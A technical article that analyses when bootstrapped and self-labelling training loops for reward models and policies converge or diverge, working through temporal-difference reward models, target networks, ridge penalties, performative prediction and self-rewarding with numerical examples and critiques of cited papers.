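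Lim and Lee's algorithm also corrects for data produced by a different policy. It multiplies each update by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each of the n actions taken. If every ratio is 2, the combined multiplier is 8 at n = 3 and over 500,000 at n = 19, so a few examples can dominate training. Zhang and colleagues use no such correction.

A developer can also combine targets with different look-aheads. TD(λ), as Rawat describes it, gives the n-step target a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. The label is the one-step target at λ = 0 and the actual outcome at λ = 1. For a linear model with on-policy data and γ = 0.95, raising λ from 0 to 0.8 lowers the contraction rate from 0.95 to 0.79. It also lowers the bound on the final error from 20 to 4.8 times the error of the best fit. Zhang and colleagues got their best accuracy at λ = 0.8 with both discount factors they tried, and lower accuracy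 at 0.9. A higher λ relies more on individual outcomes, which are noisier than the model's estimates.

### Smooth scores can be wrong

Zhang and colleagues describe their model's scores as smoother than those of an ordinary step-level model trained on hard labels. They measured an average temporal-difference error (the absolute gap between a step's score and its one-step target) of 0.174 for their model and 0.281 for the ordinary one.

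Training on such targets should reduce this gap, whether or not the scores become more accurate. With γ = 1 and no intermediate rewards, a model that scores every step 0.5 has no temporal-difference error before the last step. Even a perfect model has errors when a single step decides whether a solution with an even chance of success will succeed, because the correct score then jumps from 0.5 to 0 or 1. Halving all the scores also halves the differences between them without changing which solution ranks first. Zhang and colleagues found that their model mainly lowers the ordinary model's highest scores, which may account for part of the improvement.

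Consistency between steps does imply accuracy under a stricter condition. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) assume that the final score is exact and that every earlier score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average next score, taken over all the ways the policy might continue. These discrepancies multiply, so a score T steps from the end is within a factor of (1 + ε)ᵀ of its true value. Over ten steps, that factor is 2.6 for ε = 0.1 and 1.1 for ε = 0.01. They proved that an ε of order 1/T lets a search guided by the reward model run in polynomial instead of exponential time. Decisive steps add to the absolute errors in Zhang and colleagues' comparison but don't violate Zhu and Lu's condition, because good and bad continuations balance in the average.

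Critics, which predict the final reward from a partial response while a policy trains, are known to produce overly smooth values. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls this fault value flattening, meaning that the critic gives similar values to every point in a response. It occurs even without bootstrapping, because every point in a response is labeled with the same outcome.

### Picking the best of many solutions

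Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model could pick a correct solution from 128 or 1,024 candidates for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark. The table gives the percentage of problems where the chosen solution was right.

| Reward model | Best of 128 | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-level model | 53.4 | 56.2 |
| Temporal differences, n = 1 | 54.2 | 58.4 |
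| Temporal differences, n = 2 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| Temporal differences, n = 3 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

The best result, 58.4%, means 11 more problems solved than with the ordinary model. The paper's overview figure lists it under three-step labels, but the comparison by look-ahead lists it under n = 1. Accuracy does not rise steadily with n. When Zhang and colleagues built the reward models on Llama 3.1 8B instead, temporal differences raised accuracy by 0.8 points with 1,024 candidates and lowered it by 1.2 with 128.

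The theory gives no reason to expect steady gains from a larger n. Labels from whole solutions already avoid the mismatch that longer look-ahead corrects, so increasing n mostly reduces bias but adds noise. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) found a similar pattern when it used temporal differences to assign credit to an agent's actions. In a single run of each setting, the agent succeeded on 92.5% of simulated household tasks with one-step estimates, 92.1% with three-step estimates and 91.8% with five-step estimates.

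Zhang and colleagues did not run an off-policy stress test, which would have been more informative about stability. They could have removed most of the late steps from training, or labelled old partial solutions with scores for a newer policy's continuations. They did evaluate the finished model on solutions from a different language model, where it beat the ordinary one by 73.2% to 71.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That measures how well the scores transfer, but the model was never trained on mismatched data.

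### Training a policy on the scores

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward model to train policies, mixing its score with a reward that checks the final answer:

reward = a × process score + (1 − a) × checked answer

Results were best at a = 0.2. The paper's algorithm applies a to the checked answer, but its equation applies a to the process score, and its list of settings also gives that score a weight of 0.2.

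If both parts lie between 0 and 1, this weighting gives correct answers at least 0.8 and wrong ones at most 0.2, so the reward model cannot rank a wrong answer above a correct one. That guarantee may not have held, because the algorithm describes the process score as a logit, which has no upper limit. The paper also shows an answer with a reward of 2.58, which would be impossible if both parts were between 0 and 1.

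The next table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for four of the eight policies.

| Policy | Before training | Ordinary step-level model alone | Temporal-difference model alone | Checked answer alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 23.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.5 | 45.6 | 27.5 | 44.9 | 47.6 |
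| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 64.1 | 67.4 |

The two smallest policies collapsed when they trained on an ordinary reward model alone. The temporal-difference model alone did less damage but still left both worse than before training, so the checked answer was mainly what prevented collapse. The temporal-difference model's smoother scores did not make it a reliably better training signal. Across all eight policies, it did better than the ordinary model three times, worse four times and equally well once when each was used alone.

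The mixture had the highest average for every policy, though some margins depend on very few problems. Nearly all of its 2.7-point lead over the checked answer on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from four more correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Zhang and colleagues also did not try mixing the checked answer with the ordinary model's score, so the gain may come from the mixing and not from temporal differences. They kept the reward model fixed while the policies trained, so they did not test how it would behave if it were retrained on each new policy's solutions.

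### Bootstrapping over rounds and over tokens

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, came closer to testing the case where only outcomes are known. Their reward model scores an agent's actions in tasks such as online shopping, where individual actions aren't marked right or wrong. They set the last action's label to the outcome. For earlier actions, they blended look-aheads of different lengths with λ = 0.95. They recomputed the labels from the current model for each batch.

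Xi and colleagues compared this with a common alternative that has the policy try to finish the task 16 times from each step and labels the step 1 if any attempt succeeds. On the shopping task, a search guided by the bootstrapped model succeeded 76.0% of the time, against 70.5% for the alternative, which used 1.9 times as many tokens to build its training data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of bootstrapping, because the alternative's labels are optimistic (one lucky attempt in 16 is enough) and were built from one starting attempt per task, while the bootstrapped method used 16.

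Most of the 2026 work on critics has moved away from bootstrapped targets, which include the critic's own predictions, although *Hista and Numca* (2026) notes that popular training frameworks use them. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that training was more stable with the final reward alone as the target than with a bootstrapped target at λ = 0.99. With the bootstrapped target, the critic soon explained nearly all the variation in its targets, but the policy's training remained unstable. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) and *S3AC* (2026) also train their critics on final outcomes, and *Le Critique* (2026) advises against low values of λ because they introduce bias.

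The number of steps may explain much of this disagreement. Without discounting, the outcome's weight in a label shrinks by a factor of λ with each step back from the end. Xi and colleagues' shopping task lasts at most six rounds, so at λ = 0.95 the outcome has a weight of at least 0.77 in every label. Critics usually score every token (a word or part of a word), and at λ = 0.99 the outcome's weight 1,000 tokens from the end is about 0.00004, so the label there consists almost entirely of the critic's own estimates.

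*TRACE* (2026) keeps the comparison between neighbouring steps but takes the scores from a frozen reference model. Errors in those scores remain but cannot feed back into the reference model.

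## Freezing the labels and shrinking the weights

*TRACE* freezes the labelling model permanently, but reinforcement learning researchers rarely do. They keep a second copy, called a target network, which supplies the labels while the main model trains. The developers of deep Q-networks replaced this copy with the main model at regular intervals, and later methods moved it a little towards the main model after every step (Lee, 2026, *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*). Many developers also add a ridge penalty to shrink the weights. Each of these measures fixes only some kinds of instability.

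### Freezing the labels until the fit is complete

In the two-step model, late steps score twice as much as early ones. When the model trains only on early steps at γ = 0.9, a complete fit to the frozen labels multiplies the weight by 1.8. The frozen copy then takes the new weight, so the next labels are 1.8 times as large and the weight grows by the same factor again. Freezing the labels gives the model time to fit them, but that doesn't help here because each complete fit increases the weight.

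Freezing the labels slows the growth. With a learning rate of 0.1 and new labels after every gradient step, the weight grows by 8% per step, or about 2,200-fold in 100 steps. With new labels every ten steps, it grows 66-fold in 100 steps, and with a single set of labels, only 1.8-fold. A developer who stopped after 100 steps could easily mistake the last run for a stable one.

### Moving the copy slowly

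Let M be the factor by which a complete refit multiplies the weight, and let the averaging step τ be the fraction of the way that the copy moves towards the refitted model. Each round then multiplies the copy's weight by

1 − τ + τM

If M is −1.5, a full refit overshoots zero and lands further away on the other side. Moving halfway (τ = 0.5) gives a factor of −0.25, and the loop converges quickly. If M is 1.8, the factor is 1 + 0.8τ, which is above 1 for every positive τ, so the loop diverges however small the step.

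| Averaging step τ | M = −1.5 | M = 0.9 | M = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | −1.50 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 0.8 | −1.00 | 0.92 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 1.008 |

With many weights, the loop converges for a small enough τ if and only if every eigenvalue of the refit has a real part below 1. Averaging therefore stops overshooting and some errors that rotate as they grow, but not errors that grow in a constant direction.

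In a loop that is already stable, averaging reduces noise but slows the correction of errors. With M = 0.9, halving an error takes 7 rounds without averaging and 69 with τ = 0.1. If each refit adds an independent error of typical size 0.1, averaging reduces the long-run spread from 0.23 to 0.07. It does not reduce the long-run effect of a flaw that biases every refit in the same direction, because it shrinks the bias added each round and the correction by the same factor. If nothing corrects the errors (M = 1), averaging reduces the typical drift after 100 rounds from 1.0 to 0.1, but the drift keeps growing.

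*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that neither kind of copy changes the loop's fixed points, because the model and its copy match at any fixed point. In the earlier example with hard labels on a single pair, a model that starts at 0.40 still ends at 0.12 for any τ, but more slowly.

### How many steps to take between label updates

In practice the model takes some number of gradient steps, k, towards each set of labels and never quite finishes fitting them. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, derived a value of k that is large enough. Their main condition is that the full refit is already a contraction around the fixed point. The fitting loss must also curve upwards in every direction, and the learning rate η must be below 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest curvatures. The loop is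 then a contraction for any k above

1 + log((1 − F) / (G + F)) / log(1 − η × smallest curvature)

where F bounds the factor of a full refit and G that of a single step with fresh labels. For F = 0.85, G = 1.5, η = 0.1 and a smallest curvature of 1, 28 steps are enough. If the smallest curvature is 0.1, the formula requires 275, because the model fits that direction ten times as slowly. With noisy gradients and a constant learning rate, the model ends up near the fixed point and not exactly on it.

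Fellows and colleagues tested this on Baird's counterexample, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.01. The weights diverged when the labels changed every 1, 5 or 10 steps and converged when the labels changed every 500 steps or more. That fits the earlier result that full refits converge on this example.

Freezing the labels for a fixed number of steps stops helping if the learning rate decays to zero. Ten tiny steps towards frozen labels move the model almost exactly as far as ten tiny steps towards fresh ones, so the long-run behavior depends only on the single-step update.

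For loops whose full refit is unstable, Fellows and colleagues propose penalties that are zero when the model equals its frozen copy, so they don't move the fixed point. They state that a suitable choice always makes the refit stable. The two-step example contradicts this, at least if the fit has to have a minimum. Adding λ times the squared distance from the copy changes the factor from 1.8 to (1.8 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 1.4 for λ = 1 and 1.07 for λ = 10. The factor stays above 1 however large λ is, so the refit remains unstable. Their more general penalty also fails here, because the label still pushes the weight away from the fixed point and the penalty only shortens the move.

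Lee's 2026 theorem covers Q-learning, where each label uses the best-scoring next action, so the matrix that multiplies the error can change from round to round. The theorem assumes that full refits shrink errors under every possible sequence of these matrices and that the learning rate is within a stated range. Under these assumptions, every sufficiently long freezing period and every sufficiently small averaging step leads to the exact fixed point. Lee also notes that periods between the extremes follow no general order.

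Wu and colleagues warn that extra gradient steps between relabellings can even cause divergence when features are redundant. Suppose two near-duplicate features differ by 0.1 at the training steps but by −1 at the steps that supply the labels. At γ = 0.9, a full refit multiplies the weight on that difference by −9, while one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.99. The loop converges with up to 223 gradient steps per relabelling and diverges with 224. Because the full refit overshoots, an averaging step below 0.2 would also prevent the divergence.

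Wu and colleagues warn about exactly redundant features, but the danger seems to disappear in that case. If the two features are identical at every training step, fitting never changes the weight on their difference. That weight therefore can't diverge, though the data can't correct it either.

### Adding a ridge penalty

Unlike a frozen copy, a ridge penalty moves the fixed point. In the two-step model trained on early steps, it changes the growth factor to

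2γ / (1 + λ)

At γ = 0.9, the loop is stable for any λ above 0.8. The correct score is zero everywhere in this example, so shrinking the weight can do no harm.

Now suppose that the early step earns a reward r and the late steps earn nothing. The early step's true value is r, and the late steps' true value is 0. Each round gives

next w = (r + 1.8 × current w) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the factor is 0.9, and the weight converges to 5r from any starting point. The early score is then five times too high and every late step scores 10r instead of 0, so both errors are larger than they would be if the model scored every step 0.

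Mixing the known outcome into each label, with weight α, also stabilises this loop. The table compares the two cures at equal growth factors.

| Growth factor | Ridge penalty λ | Early score | Outcome weight α | Early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 5.0r | 0.50 | 10r |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.83r | 0.67 | 2.5r |
| 0.36 | 4 | 0.31r | 0.80 | 1.6r |
| 0.18 | 9 | 0.12r | 0.90 | 1.2r |

Both loops are badly wrong when they are only just stable. As the penalty grows, the early score passes the right answer (at λ = 1.8) and continues toward zero, whereas increasing the outcome weight makes the score approach the right answer and stay there. A developer who doesn't know the right answer can't tell whether λ is right just because the loop has settled.

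Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, combined a ridge penalty with a slowly averaged copy. They proved that, for a linear model on off-policy data, the weights converge with probability 1 to the only solution of

(C − γK + λI) × weights = b

The theorem has several conditions:

- No feature is a combination of the others, and the policy that collects the data keeps visiting every situation and action.
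- Both learning rates shrink towards zero, and the copy's shrinks faster, so the main model has ever more time to catch up.
- The features are small enough relative to √λ.
- The algorithm cuts back any weights that leave a certain region, which must be large enough to contain the solution.

The second condition is why decaying learning rates cause no problem here but do when the copy changes every k steps. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson say that scaling the features down easily satisfies the third condition. But scaling also changes the fit, because halving every feature has the same effect as quadrupling λ.

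They also bound the solution's error. The part of the bound that comes from the penalty grows with λ and with (1/p)^2.5, where p is the rarest situation's share of the data. If p is 1%, the second factor is 100,000.

Zhang, Yao and Whiteson tested a two-state example by Kolter, in which the features can represent the true values almost perfectly. Without a penalty, the error became arbitrarily large when the first state made up about 71% of the data. A λ of 0.01 left a spike in the error, while 0.02 and 0.03 removed it. On Baird's counterexample, training converged with the slowly averaged copy even at λ = 0, but diverged with a mild penalty and no copy. They leave open when a copy suffices without a penalty. Part of the answer lies in the fitted factor M, since refits contract on Baird's counterexample but not on the two-step example.

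They point out that when the policy is fixed, a strong enough penalty guarantees stability without the copy. They need the copy for Q-learning, where the best action changes with the weights and it is unclear whether any penalty would be enough on its own. A reward model that scores a fixed policy's partial solutions falls under the simpler case.

### Penalties that make the answer worse

A small penalty can make the solution less accurate before a larger one improves it. In the two-step example with a reward, the weight at the fixed point is r/(λ − 0.8), where λ is the penalty. Without a penalty the weight is −1.25r, which has the wrong sign. It becomes −3.3r at λ = 0.5 and −10r at λ = 0.7. Just above λ = 0.8, where the loop first becomes stable, the weight is very large and positive.

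Manek and Kolter (2022), in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, found the same effect in a three-state process with γ = 0.99 and two features that can represent the true values almost exactly. When the third state makes up 90% of the training data, the error grows without bound as λ approaches 0.0634, although it is much smaller with no penalty.

They also found training frequencies for which no penalty strength makes the model more accurate than one that scores every state zero. As λ grows, the weights shrink to zero from the wrong side and never pass near a good solution. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson's bound still holds in this case, but it is thousands of times larger than the all-zero model's error, so it gives no useful assurance.

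Setting λ high enough to rule out any blow-up is a common precaution that may not help. Manek and Kolter give an example where every such value makes a previously good model worse than one that always predicts zero. In another example, the best λ for one set of training frequencies gives useless or nearly useless results for two others. This sensitivity matters for a self-labelling loop with a confidence threshold, because the threshold changes the training mix from round to round while λ usually stays the same.

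Manek and Kolter then examined a method that reweights off-policy data to look on-policy, which removes the cause of the instability. The method has to learn the weights, which it does with a ridge penalty. In their example, it finds nearly correct values without the penalty, but certain penalty strengths distort the weights enough to make the error arbitrarily large. They saw similar failures in a small neural network trained on a nine-state process.

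### Gradient temporal-difference methods

Ordinary temporal-difference learning moves a score towards its label without accounting for how the same weight change moves the label. Gradient temporal-difference methods include this effect. They follow the true gradient of the squared distance between the current scores and the scores that a full refit would produce. Rawat names GTD2 and TDC as examples, and notes that they converge on off-policy data when the model is linear.

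In the two-step example, a refit turns w into 1.8w, so the distance between the two is 0.8 times the size of w. Gradient descent on half the squared distance, with a learning rate of 0.1, multiplies w by 0.936 per step. The method therefore converges to zero on a problem that neither freezing nor averaging can fix. With a reward of r at the early step, however, it converges to −1.25r, which is the fixed point of the original loop but has the wrong sign.

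These methods need a second set of weights, trained to predict the gap between label and score, because one sampled step gives a biased estimate of the gradient. Fellows and colleagues report that few people use these methods, since the second learning rate is hard to tune and the extra weights can add noise. Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2020) developed a variant called TD with Regularized Corrections, which matches ordinary temporal-difference learning where the ordinary method works well and remains sound where the ordinary method diverges.

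A developer who trains only a linear scoring layer can often skip these methods and solve (C − γK) × weights = b directly. With 4,096 features, C and K have about 17 million entries each, which is small enough for a direct solve. This avoids the need for a training loop to converge, but the solution may still be bad.

### Slowly averaged teachers in language models

The closest language-model evidence comes from systems that train on their own majority votes. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) trained models on mathematics questions without showing them the answers. The usual method for this samples several responses to a question, takes the most common final answer as the label, and rewards the responses that match it. This works at first but often collapses later, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time earns full reward. In one of the paper's examples, the model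 correctly works out that the answer is 142 and then gives 0 as its final answer.

Co-rewarding tests two main remedies. In Co-rewarding-I, another language model rephrases each question without changing the answer. The trained model answers both versions eight times, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. In Co-rewarding-II, a teacher model, whose weights are a slow moving average of the trained model's weights, writes eight responses to each question, and their majority answer becomes the label. The trained model's share in each update of the average starts at about 0.01 and falls towards zero during the run.

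Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested a teacher that never changes. Its label accuracy stayed nearly flat, while the slowly averaged teacher's labels became steadily more accurate. When the current model labelled its own responses, label accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. The table gives test scores, in per cent, for Qwen3-8B trained on about 14,000 competition questions.

| Source of the labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
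|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 |
| Current model | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 |
| Teacher never updated | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 |
| Slowly averaged teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 |
| Correct answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 |

The current model's scores are far too high for a collapsed model, so they presumably come from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. Correct answers still produced much better results on MATH500 and AMC, but not on GSM8K, where the questions are easier.

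Training with a fixed teacher is stable because the student's mistakes cannot affect the labels. The student still improves a lot by learning to give in one attempt the answer that the teacher reaches by a vote over eight attempts. Once it can do that, it can learn little more from the same labels. Updating the teacher lets the next vote draw on the student's progress. Removing the updates lowered all three scores in the table and most of the other scores that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report.

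The bad fixed point still exists under slow averaging, because a teacher that always answers 0 would train the student to answer 0. But the student gets no reward for answering 0 until the teacher's majority answer is also 0, so training pushes against a brief drift towards 0. When the labels come from the current model's majority vote, the same drift changes them immediately.

The runs were also too short to show whether a given averaging rate prevents collapse or only postpones it beyond the end of the run. Under the published schedule, the starting weights still make up about 23% of the teacher after 300 steps, roughly the length of the longest runs. In the linear loop, even a direction with M = 1.8 would grow little more than threefold in that time.

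Rewriting the questions protected the model less reliably. Co-rewarding-I remained stable on the MATH training set but collapsed on the competition questions. Its labels still come from the current model, which can get full reward by answering 0 to both the original and the rewritten question.

*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu et al., 2025) pools votes from the current model and a slowly averaged copy of it. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary self-voting peaked at 79.2% on MATH500 and fell to 47.5% by the end of training, while the version with the averaged copy finished at 79.7%. Sampling more responses per question without the copy only delayed the collapse. The copy casts only a quarter of the votes, so it can change the label only when the current model's responses disagree. This may be why it has to act before a wrong answer takes over.

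BYOL, a system that learns from its own predictions about images, can avoid collapse without a slowly averaged teacher. Its developers first thought the averaging was necessary, but *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) recounts later experiments in which treating the teacher's outputs as constants during each update was enough. Averaging made the targets steadier and improved the results.

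*It Takes Two* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a language model learning to handle private information appropriately. The model deteriorated markedly within a few epochs when its current version was the teacher, and a fixed teacher became outdated. A slowly averaged teacher gave the best balance. In the main experiments, each update moved this teacher 0.1% of the way toward the current model.

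## When the model also writes the responses it scores

So far, the reward model has influenced its own training mainly through the labels, while the responses came from a fixed dataset or a fixed policy. In practice, developers train a policy on the reward model's scores and then use the new policy's responses as the next round's data. The scores then affect both which responses enter the training set and how the model labels them.

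### Soft labels tolerate any choice of responses

In the linear loop with soft self-labels, this second path does little harm. The unlabelled covariance U cancels out of the fixed point, so the fixed point stays the same even if a new policy changes U every round.

Convergence needs a separate check, because the earlier guarantee used U to measure distance. The distance between two models can instead be defined without U, as the squared difference between their predicted gaps, summed over the human-labelled comparisons only, plus λ times the squared difference between their weights. A short calculation shows that no round can increase this distance, whatever responses the policy supplies. Even a policy that chose the most damaging responses possible could only slow convergence.

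This holds if every round keeps the same human labels and if those labels or the ridge penalty constrain every direction. It fails for hard or sharpened labels. It also does not cover a loop in which people judge each new policy's responses, because the human labels then depend on the reward model.

### How strongly the data may respond

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models that influence the data they later train on. Their example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the customer more interest, and so makes default more likely. Each round fits a new model to the data that the previous model produced. Their convergence condition uses three quantities:

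- Sensitivity is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the weights. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift examples to turn one dataset into the other.
- Smoothness is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in an example or in the weights.
- Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount, here called the curvature.

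Retraining is then a contraction with a rate of at most

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature

and converges to a single stable model if this number, written R from here on, is below 1. A unit change in the weights moves the data by at most the sensitivity. That tilts the loss at its old minimum by at most sensitivity × smoothness, and the more sharply the loss curves, the less a tilt can move its minimum.

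Their coin-tossing example also fits annotators who see the reward model's score before they judge a response and lean towards it. Say a feature is +1 or −1, the model predicts approval with probability 1/2 + w × feature, and the annotators actually approve with probability

1/2 + (0.2 + 0.25 × w) × feature

Fitting by squared error sets the next w to 0.2 + 0.25 × the current w. Starting from zero, w goes to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and settles at about 0.267. The sensitivity is 0.25, and the smoothness and curvature are both 2, so R is 0.25. This is exactly the factor by which w's distance from its final value shrinks with each fit.

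Without the annotators' lean, the weight would be 0.2, so the stable model has partly caused the judgments it matches. A weight of 0.4 would give a lower loss (0.170 against 0.179), because it pushes the annotators towards more extreme opinions, which are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call that weight performatively optimal, and prove that it must be close to the stable weight if the loss is strongly convex and the sensitivity is low. It is a poor goal for a reward model, since part of its low loss comes from influencing the annotators.

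The theorem needs all three conditions. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss has no curvature, the weight can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond to it. The Bradley–Terry loss has almost no curvature on comparisons where the model is nearly certain, so a ridge penalty may have to supply it. The finite-sample version of the theorem is also of little use for text, because the number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

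*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still gives these conditions for repeated retraining and notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of them fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) does not require a convex loss, but makes different assumptions about how the data respond. Neither paper gives developers a practical way to calculate R for a large language model.

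### New human labels can still make a loop swing

Response length shows how a loop can become unstable even when people supply every label. Imagine a reward model whose only feature is length, and readers who like longer answers up to a point. If the policy typically writes ℓ hundred words, the weight that best fits new human comparisons is 1 − 0.5ℓ. The policy in turn writes 1 + s × w hundred words, where s is how strongly it responds to the reward. Together these give

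next w = 0.5 − 0.5s × current w

With s = 1, the factor is −0.5 and the loop converges. With s = 3, it is −1.5 and the loop diverges. Starting from a weight of 0.3, the policy's responses go from 190 words to 115, then 228, 59 and 312. The fixed point of 160 words is a reasonable length, but each round overshoots it by more than the last.

Slow averaging cures this kind of instability, as it did in the earlier loop with the same factor. Reducing s works too, and most developers already have a setting that does it. They train the policy with a penalty on its KL divergence from a reference policy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to a response. For a choice between two responses, the best policy under this penalty shifts the reference policy's log-odds by

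score gap / penalty strength

so halving the penalty doubles the shift. With no penalty at all, the best policy always writes the top-scoring response. A tiny change in the scores can then replace one response with another, and no finite sensitivity describes the result.

### Data that the policy does not influence

Mixing in data from outside the loop lowers the rate directly. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let a share α of each round's data come from a source that the model does not affect. The rate becomes at most (1 − α) × R, so the loop is a contraction whenever

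α > 1 − 1/R

Soft self-labels on fixed inputs have R = 1 under squared error, which gives the earlier rate of 1 − α. The condition for sharpened labels has the same form, with the sharpening factor s in place of R.

The α in this result is the weight on human labels, excluding new judgments of the current policy's responses. Those are excluded because the reward model influenced which responses people judged. In the length example, α was zero even though every label was human. The loop with the factor −1.5 would converge if more than a third of the comparisons came from a fixed set with the same variation in length.

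Lee and Zrnic also allow the outside data to change over time, as it would if users' tastes changed. The stable model then moves, and retraining follows it with a lag. If the stable model moves by at most 0.01 per round and the rate is 0.9, the lag is eventually at most 0.01 / (1 − 0.9), or 0.1.

The theorem uses the smallest outside share in any round, not the average over the run. In the Gemma experiment with a confidence threshold, the human share fell from about 0.57 to 0.43 as more self-labels passed the threshold. Under the theorem's condition, this lowers the largest safe R from 2.3 to 1.75.

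### Rewarding the most likely response

*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, from early 2026, analyses a loop with no outside data, where the reward is the policy's own log-probability for each response. In each round the policy writes n pairs of responses and trains on the differences between their rewards.

The analysis follows a quantity called the policy condition number, κ (unrelated to the eigenvalue ratio κ in self-distillation). It is the average over prompts of

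1 / (probability of the policy's most likely response)

A policy that puts all its probability on one response for each prompt has κ = 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over M responses has κ = M. Even the most likely response can have a very low probability, so κ can be very large. If that response has 100 tokens and the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, κ is about 38,000.

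The paper first proves a limit on what a single round can achieve. It counts a prompt as a failure if the trained policy gives its own favourite response a probability of one half or less. For some difficult problems, every algorithm of this kind fails on a share of prompts of at least roughly

√(κ₀ × log(number of candidate policies) / n)

where κ₀ belongs to the starting policy. Leaving out the logarithm and constants, κ₀ = 100 and n = 10,000 give a failure rate of 10%, and reducing it to 1% takes a hundred times as many samples.

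The threshold of one half matters for greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. For example, a policy might begin with "A" 60% of the time, followed by one of two equally likely endings, and with "B" 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. Greedy decoding picks "A", but the most likely complete response begins with "B", at 40% compared with 30% for each response that begins with "A".

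For repeated rounds, the main theorem gives an upper bound. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the policy gives its favourite response a probability of at most 1 − δ is no more than roughly

1/(mδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that the policy gives to its most likely response, across all prompts and rounds. The margin m is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely, also across all prompts and rounds. The theorem assumes that c and m are both above zero and that the class of available policies contains the best solution to each round's training problem.

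Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting policy, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. This follows from an upper bound on κ that approaches its limit at a contraction rate of about 1/(1 + √(nc)), which is 1/11 when n = 10,000 and c = 0.01.

The paper concludes that repeated self-rewarding corrects a poor start. It argues that the early rounds make the policy consistent with itself, after which the error depends mainly on the amount of data. It describes this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, and notes that published experiments show the same pattern of quick early gains followed by a plateau.

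The bound supports much less than that. Because c also covers the starting policy, κ₀ is at most 1/c, and the second term in the brackets can't exceed the first. The bound therefore falls by at most half, however many rounds the loop runs. The proof's limit for κ adds no information, because it is at least 1 + 1/c and the definition of c already guarantees that κ is at most 1/c. The contraction applies to a bound on κ, so it does not imply that two different policies move closer together.

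The assumptions are also strict. The smallest confidence and margin over all prompts may be extremely close to zero even if the policy is confident on most of them. For the 100-token response above, c is at most 1/38,000, so the rate at n = 10,000 is no better than 0.66.

### Growing confidence in a wrong answer

Without sampling noise, each round has an exact solution. Each response's new probability is its old probability raised to a power above 1, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The paper is inconsistent about the power. Its stated objective gives 1 + β, where β is a training setting, while its loss function and proof give 1 + 1/β. The two formulas match at β = 1, where the power is 2.

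With a power of 2, a policy that gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.45 changes as follows:

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

By the paper's measure, the policy improves every round. The theorem is consistent with this because it bounds the policy's confidence in its own most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. The update doubles the log-odds, as does a sharpened self-label with s = 2 and no human labels. Two policies that start by giving the same answer probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 therefore move towards 0 and 1.

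The theorem requires a β no larger than about 1/√n. For n = 10,000 that is 0.01, which makes the power in the proof 101. One exact round would raise the wrong answer's probability from 0.55 to almost 1. The stated objective would give a power of only 1.01, and the log-odds would take about 70 rounds to double. Anyone applying the result needs to know which version their code implements.

Accuracy can also improve in the same model. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the policy gives one of them a probability of 0.6, and this more likely answer is right on 70% of the questions. Sampled answers are right 54% of the time at first. Over four rounds with a power of 2, this rises to 58%, 63%, 68% and then 70%, where it stays. Accuracy rises because the policy stops sampling the less likely answer, which helps when the more likely answer is usually right. The more likely answer stays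 the same on every question, so quick early gains followed by a plateau don't show that the loop has corrected any mistakes.

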